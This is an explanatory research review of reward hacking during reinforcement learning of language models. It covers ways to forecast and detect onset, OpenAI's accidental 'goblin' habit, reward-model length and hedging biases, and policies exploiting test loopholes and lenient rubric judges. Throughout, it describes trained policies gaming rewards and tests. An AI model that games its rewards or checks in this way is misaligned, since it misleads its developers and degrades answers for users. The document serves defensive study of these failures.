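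EleutherAI, in its work on leading indicators of reward hacking, tried to measure rare hacks using importance sampling. The researchers gave a model the openings of reasoning that tended to lead to a hack, let it continue, and counted the hacks. They then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those openings itself. For example, if 10% of the openings lead to a hack, and the model is 10,000 times less likely to write them than the source they came from, the estimated hacking rate is 0.001%.

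At the first checkpoint, this method gave a hack rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Most early hacks contained no reasoning about cheating, so the method's openings about cheating missed the usual way hacks arose. A very low estimate from this method is therefore not evidence of safety.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. Measured over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated six cases in which a model later used an exploit more than 10% of the time from ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on hacks, which made them easy to tell apart. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning on examples of hacks, so it doesn't show that the trend would predict hacking in reinforcement learning.

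### A checklist before training

A developer can learn a good deal about a known hack from a few thousand responses. The sample sizes below follow Lyu and colleagues, except in the last row, which follows Deng and colleagues.

| What to measure | Sample | What it can tell | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting propensity of each known hack | 16 responses to each of 250 training prompts | Which hacks are common enough to spread soon | Whether a rarer hack will spread in a longer run |
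| The judge's false-positive rate for each hack | The exact text of the hack on about 470 prompts | The average bonus for the hack | How the judge treats other versions of it |
| The judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's responses | At least 200 responses | Whether the hack earns more than an average response | How this will change as the policy learns |
| Exposure | No new responses | Which hack is likely to come first, and a rough date | Which hack will dominate later |
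| Onset under other recipes | Ten small training runs and up to 1,024 responses per prompt | Which recipes are likely to delay hacking | Anything about hacks that the detector misses |

If a hack never appears in 4,000 responses, its starting propensity is probably below 0.075%. If the judge rejects the hack on all 470 prompts, the judge's false-positive rate for that hack is probably below 0.6%. The responses should come from the actual training prompts, including any system prompt. In one of Prime Intellect's experiments, "silver" took over at step 41 instead of step 64 when the one-billion-parameter model was told not to write about metals, perhaps because the instruction made the word more likely.

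If a hack is a fixed text, a developer can compute the probability that the starting policy writes it instead of sampling. In Lyu and colleagues' core runs, exposure based on the probability of the whole text had an AUROC of 0.976, about the same as with sampling. Using the average probability per token lowered the AUROC to 0.543, barely better than guessing, because that measure favors short, repetitive texts.

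Suppose a developer plans 300 steps of GRPO on hard maths problems, with 256 responses per step. In 4,000 test responses, hack A appears 60 times and hack B 14 times. The judge accepts hack A on 60% of problems and hack B on 90%. It accepts 20% of the starting policy's responses overall.

Hack A has an exposure of 256 × 0.015 × 0.6 = 2.3, and hack B has an exposure of 256 × 0.0035 × 0.9 = 0.8, so A should come first. Lyu and colleagues' formula predicts onset at about step 119, with a 90% window from about step 64 to step 222. B could still replace A later because the judge accepts it more often. The counts have somewhat more random error than they would with 4,000 independent responses, because each prompt supplies 16 responses, but this error is unlikely to reverse the order.

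Now suppose the developer switches to easier problems, on which the judge accepts 64% of responses, and nothing else changes. The exposures stay the same, but A now earns slightly less than an average response and should become rarer. B still earns more than average, so it is now the greater risk, which a developer who looked only at exposure would miss.

The predicted onset step is the least reliable part of the forecast. The formula comes from one small policy and one set of training settings, and in the later two-pattern test all six runs reached onset early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. A developer with a different setup can trust the ranking more than the predicted step.

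### Warning signs during training

More evidence is available once training starts. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding policies with tests that had three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. Their warning score is the share of hacks for which the policy's answers rated highly on all three questions.

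The score passed 35% around step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained level of 25%. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of responses were hacks, hacking rose within 20 steps to an average of 37% if the score was high, but only to 5% if it was low.

That contrast may exaggerate what the score adds. A checkpoint with 4% hacking and one with 0.1% both count as below 5%, but the two-option model predicts much faster growth for the first. The 40-step lead depends on the two thresholds, and a lower threshold for hacking itself would also have given an earlier warning.

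In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues switched a policy that was already hacking to a correct reward. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the warning score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They see this as a sign that the policy had kept its understanding of the loopholes. A higher starting rate could also explain the faster return, because under the plain gradient, starting at 3% instead of 0.4% would shorten the wait by about the same factor. Either way, a policy that has hacked before needs to be measured again before its next run.

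### Dating onset from logs

Without a forecast, developers may have to work out afterwards when hacking began. Wang and colleagues built an agent for this, using a language model with analysis tools to read the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy rewards from a training log. They withheld the clean scores and the identity of the feature they had planted. The agent compares early and late responses, guesses what has changed, measures how common the change is at steps in between, and searches more closely around the steps where its frequency starts to rise.

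The agent was tested on the six CHERRL runs that ended in hacking and compared with two other methods. One gave the agent's language model the tools of a general coding agent. The other, a fixed monitor, checked three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

| Run | Reference onset | Detection agent | General coding agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
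| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 [478, 492] | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 [115, 161] | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 [301, 443] | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 [460, 466] | 454 | 474 | missed |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 [91, 95] | 86 | 96 | missed |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 [68, 79] | 75 | 91 | missed |

The detection agent's dates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where hacking developed slowly and the agent's date still fell inside the reference interval. Its average error on the other five runs was under eight steps. The general coding agent used the same model and had an average error of 33 steps, so the search procedure helped.

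The fixed monitor missed all three HealthBench runs, even when it was shown the proxy rewards. A friendly closing in one medical answer looks harmless, and becomes suspicious only when a reader notices that such closings were rare early in training and became widespread later. Comparing only the first and last steps isn't enough to date onset. In an exploratory trial with another model, the agent did this on the lexical VerInstruct run and dated onset to step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116.

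The agent can date the onset accurately and still misidentify the cause. On the tone run, where the planted bias rewarded blessing phrases, its estimate was only seven steps late, but it described the problem as padding with commentary about the answer. Someone who used that description to repair the judge might fix the wrong thing.

The agent costs about five cents per log, so developers could run it routinely if it rarely raised false alarms. Wang and colleagues' test can't establish its false alarm rate, because all six logs contained hacking. Measuring that rate could start with the two CHERRL runs without hacking.

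## From planted biases to biases nobody planted

In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues knew which feature the reward was biased toward and what each response would have scored without that bias. In ordinary training, developers usually know neither. They may also combine several rewards, each with its own biases. OpenAI trains with "reward signals from a variety of sources", according to a company post that Willison (2025) quotes.

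### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a bias that entered production training by accident. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a new investigation linked it to "Nerdy", an optional personality that told the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

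The investigators then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. That percentage requires at least 21 datasets. If the reward were unbiased, the creature outputs would score higher in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1% of the time, so the bias is probably real.

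The strength of this bias is unknown. The 76.2% is how often the difference was positive, not how large it was, and OpenAI doesn't report how much weight the Nerdy reward had relative to the other rewards. We can't infer the strength from the word's growth either. A rise of 175% adds about 1 to the log-odds of a rare word. With β at 0.04, a bonus of 0.04 would produce that rise if training ran to its optimum, but a much larger bonus could produce the same rise in a short run.

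The feature cost is only partly known. Any large language model can easily write "goblin", so production difficulty was low. But OpenAI reports relative increases, not the word's starting share. A 175% rise could have started from one response in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and under the plain policy gradient, the policy would take much longer to exploit the bias from the lower share.

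The correlation with quality is also unmeasured. The audit compared different answers to the same task, so the answers that mentioned creatures may have scored higher for some other reason. Playful answers are probably more likely to mention goblins, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The word could then have spread by hitchhiking, as the keyword did in the experiments by Hahm and colleagues. Replacing the word "goblin" in each answer and scoring the answer again would isolate its effect, but OpenAI reports no such test.

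Also, even an accurate clean score might not have fallen as goblin mentions became more common. A single "little goblin" can be charming, as OpenAI points out, and the habit becomes a problem only when it recurs across many answers. A judge that scores one answer at a time can't detect that repetition.

Training applied the Nerdy reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For a rare word, that means a nearly equal rise in log-odds. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments suggest that a habit can spread this way because every prompt updates the same parameters. CHERRL applied its bonus to all prompts, so its experiments couldn't show whether a habit learned on some prompts carries over to others.

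The habit also reached the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, where OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. Fine-tuning on such examples would raise the starting propensity for the next round of reinforcement learning, much as a small share of cheating solutions did in *Countdown-Code*. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Removing a biased reward may therefore not remove the habit if the model's outputs have already become training data.

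### Length bias before and after correction

Length is a natural bias with a longer record of attempts to correct it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Improvement within bins accounted for only 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions.

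The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer was to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the reward model. Length alone can't explain this result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced longer answers than training with the formula did, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. They also warn that their evaluator, a set of language models, may favor length.

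Correcting the bias was difficult. A length penalty stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets. Balancing the WebGPT preference data by length moved the reward model's correlation with length from 0.72 to −0.13, but lowered the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Developers have since trained reward models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four of these models and an older one based on DeBERTa. On maths questions, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, first in a short version (171 words on average) and then in a long one (477 words). On other questions, they measured how much accuracy fell when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". They also measured how often a model that could identify the right answer preferred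 a wrong one the user had suggested.

| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, long correct answer | Loss from hedging | Preferred the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
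| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The older model favored long answers, but the correction went too far, and all four newer models penalized them. The three Skywork models came from the same training pipeline, but their biases differed in size, so a developer can't assume that a new reward model has its predecessor's biases.

To compare these biases with CHERRL's, we can assume that the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is normally distributed and convert each accuracy to an average gap in standard deviations. Lengthening the correct answer raises that gap by about 1.0 standard deviation for DeBERTa and lowers it by 0.2 to 0.7 for the newer models. CHERRL's bonuses of 0.3 to 1.0 would equal about 1.1 to 3.5 standard deviations, assuming clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The planted biases were therefore probably stronger than these length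 biases, even though the long answers had nearly three times as many words. That would make CHERRL's onsets earlier than those of a typical natural bias with the same feature cost. The comparison is loose because the maths gaps come from many questions and CHERRL's spread is assumed.

The measured bias also depends on the prompts. Skywork-Llama-8B penalized long maths answers, but its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models. This difference matters when developers choose a test set for a bias correction.

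Some biases are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues deleted a single direction associated with hedging from each reward model's activations, which brought the hedging penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The same method failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses. These figures don't show how much of any bias a policy would learn, and in the *Behavioral Canaries* experiments policies learned only a small part.

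### When a correction moves the bias

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward, at three strengths including zero, and ran four seeds at each strength for 600 steps.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
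|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which means the penalty caused the change.

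Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it. At the strongest penalty setting, a ten-token hedge reduced the reward by 0.8 units. Fein and colleagues found in their tests that the same reward model also penalized hedging heavily, so the policy gained reward both from shorter answers and from sounding sure.

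This explanation accounts for the rise in confidence better than for the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Some of that loss may have come directly from the pressure to be brief, for example if shorter answers left out facts that would have helped the policy reach the right answer. Repeating the runs with hedging phrases exempt from the penalty would show how much of the accuracy loss came from the rise in confidence.

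### Why a fixed test set can't detect the move

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, called an audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from such a set can distinguish removing a bias from moving it or overcorrecting it. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set. To prove it, they construct four starting policies for which every audit score is identical but the same correction has different results.

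A simplified version uses the Price equation. Suppose that length, confidence and reward are jointly normal under the starting policy, and that training runs to its optimum with a KL penalty. Subtracting *k* from the reward for every word then changes average confidence by

−*k* × Cov(confidence, length) / β

Suppose the standard deviation is 100 words for length and 0.1 for confidence, *k* is 0.0004 and β is 0.04. The penalty then shortens the average answer by 100 words. If confidence and length are unrelated in the starting policy, confidence stays the same. If their correlation is −0.4, because the policy's confident answers tend to be short, confidence rises by 0.04. The audit scores are the same in both cases because neither policy generated the audit responses.

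The problem extends to the bias strength and correlation measured in earlier experiments. A fixed bonus like CHERRL's stays the same as the policy changes, but a learned reward model has no such constant. Its estimated preference for length depends on the responses used to measure it, and training changes the responses the policy produces. A strength or correlation measured before training may therefore be wrong for the trained policy.

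Lamparth and colleagues show this with a published method for correcting length bias. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the correction. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more for training.

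### Testing on policies that have started to move

Lamparth and colleagues propose measuring the responses that optimization actually produces. They prove that comparing the policies optimized before and after a correction distinguishes the outcomes, if the comparison includes true reward and every relevant unwanted feature. They recommend running best-of-*n* sampling or a short training run with the corrected reward model. They also advise developers to use at least two starting policies from different model families, and to track at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

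A survey of 30 published correction methods found none with enough reported evidence to establish that it had removed a bias. Five lowered the true reward in at least one setting. Twelve of the other 25 improved the true reward on optimized responses, but their effects on the other features were not reported.

Best-of-*n* sampling takes less compute than a short training run, but its outputs stay fairly close to the original policy's distribution. Choosing the best of 64 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats, so the test would miss a decline that starts at a higher divergence. A rare feature may also not appear in any of the 64 responses. A short training run can move the policy further, though it may still end before the problem appears.

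Both tests also need something close to a true score, which ordinary training lacks. Developers can pay for careful grading of a few hundred responses even if they can't afford it for every training step, so it is practical for occasional checks, as long as the graders don't share the reward's bias.

Tracking only known features would have missed the goblins, but newer tools look for biases without a predefined list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for one reward model's preferences on 50 pairs of responses, tested them on altered responses, and identified six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from such candidates improved three reward models on two tests of bias. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the RewardBench2 preference data and found known biases, such as length and formatting, without having them specified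 in advance. In the maths subset, it found that a teacherly opening predicted preference better than correctness did.

These searches find candidate biases but don't predict which ones a policy will exploit. *UNMASK* examined preference labels in that test, so it found shortcuts that a reward model could learn, not ones that a particular model has learned. To estimate which shortcut a policy would exploit, a developer would still need to know the policy's starting propensity to use each one and how much each one affects reward. SimHack has a similar limit because it needs a program that can recognize the hack.

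### Rubric judges without a planted bonus

Two 2026 studies trained policies with ordinary rubric judges and used stronger judges in place of the true score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used medical and science questions. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the policy's newly credited rubric criteria that all three judges on a reference panel rejected.

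With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. On responses from the starting policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B did, but training against it produced about seven times as many wrong credits. An error rate measured before training can therefore understate how many wrong credits training against a weaker judge will produce.

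The exploited errors were also less distinct than a planted phrase. The judges gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, left a required claim unstated, or covered the right topic without the specific point. Each type of error made up roughly a third of more than 53,000 wrong credits, and the proportions hardly changed during training. Wrong credits were already common at the first measurement, so there was no quiet period and no clear onset. CHERRL's dates describe the spread of a single rare feature, which is a different process from a gradual increase in many small errors.

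The rubric can be the source of the bias. After the policy trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, panel judges using the rubric preferred it to the original policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct or for leaving something out. CHERRL's clean score comes from a judge applying a rubric, so it could miss this kind of problem entirely.

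*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the measure is how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The measure takes little compute and can help decide when to stop training against a weak judge. But it uses the rubric as the standard, and in the runs with the stronger judge it kept improving even though judges without the rubric preferred the original policy.

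The other study, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the reference score. On a medical benchmark, the largest policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On a science benchmark, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak.

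A judge with a fixed bias for or against a feature can bend a curve, because its average error changes as the feature spreads. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias would only shift the curve by a constant amount, but that holds when the judge adds the same amount to every response. CHERRL's bonus was fixed, and the gap between proxy reward and clean score still grew. Similarly, a reference judge that unfairly disliked tidy bulleted summaries could produce a falling curve even if quality stayed constant. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a reference judge's errors might change with the policy, and they looked for other evidence. They found that the policy's responses had become less varied and more like templates late in training, which supports their reading.

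### Policy size

Most of the planted-bias experiments used policies with four billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not hold for larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed earlier comparisons of models of different sizes. Some reported that reward hacking got worse with size, some that it got better, and some that it hardly changed. Most of the comparisons covered only two to five sizes.

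Newer results are mixed too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel at first rejected near 39% of newly earned credits, and that share rose by about 25 points. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but their new credits were no more reliable. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on the medical benchmark, the average reference score late in training was 3.5 points below its peak for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, 4.7 below for the 4-billion one and 3.0 below for the 8-billion one.

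*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger policies hacked less on questions about images, but with the weaker of two rewards, a 32-billion-parameter policy still gave worse answers than the fine-tuned baseline in 54.9% of comparisons. An effect seen in smaller models can also reverse in larger ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested training for consistent answers on models that already tended to hack. This training reduced hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none at 70 billion, where hacking increased on average.

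There is therefore good evidence that hacking persists in policies of up to 32 billion parameters, but only weak evidence on whether it starts sooner or spreads faster in larger ones. Larger models may produce some features more easily, which would lower one kind of feature cost. They may also solve more tasks without hacking, which would reduce the advantage of a hack. The goblin case shows that a lexical habit can spread in a frontier model, but OpenAI gives no onset date or growth rate to compare with CHERRL's.

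### Several biases, matters of degree and changing judges

CHERRL planted one bias in each run, but Wang and colleagues describe a natural judge as having several entangled biases. Group normalization would make even two unrelated biases affect each other. Suppose that clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and that half of a group's responses earn a bonus of 0.5 for a rigid layout. The standard deviation of the rewards is then

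√(0.2² + 0.5² × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

If a second feature is still rare at this point, it has only about 63% of the advantage it would have without the layout bonus. Once every response has the layout, the standard deviation returns to 0.2 and the second feature spreads faster. A developer might see one habit level off and another start to spread quickly soon afterwards, even though the reward hadn't changed. An experiment with two planted biases could test this prediction.

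CHERRL's features were also either present or absent, while length and confidence vary by degree. Training can exaggerate such features from the first step, so the onset of exploitation depends mostly on where the researcher sets the threshold. The Gaussian model suits these features better than the two-option model, though its assumptions are untested for most natural biases.

Finally, the judge and rubric in CHERRL stayed the same throughout each run. Yang and colleagues varied what the judge rewards by dropping a random 30 or 50% of the rubric criteria at each step. The judge scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. The largest policy's reference score on the science benchmark fell by 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, and by 16.4 points with about half the criteria dropped at each step. The peaks were similar, so the change mainly slowed the later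 decline.

Dropping criteria at random doesn't change their average relative importance, so a calculation based only on average bias strength would miss this benefit. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added noise discourages responses that depend on a single criterion, though they present this only as an intuition. Developers also replace judges and rewrite rubrics between training runs, which can change the false-positive rates and the policy's incentives. An exposure estimate made for the old judge therefore can't be applied to the new one without new measurements.
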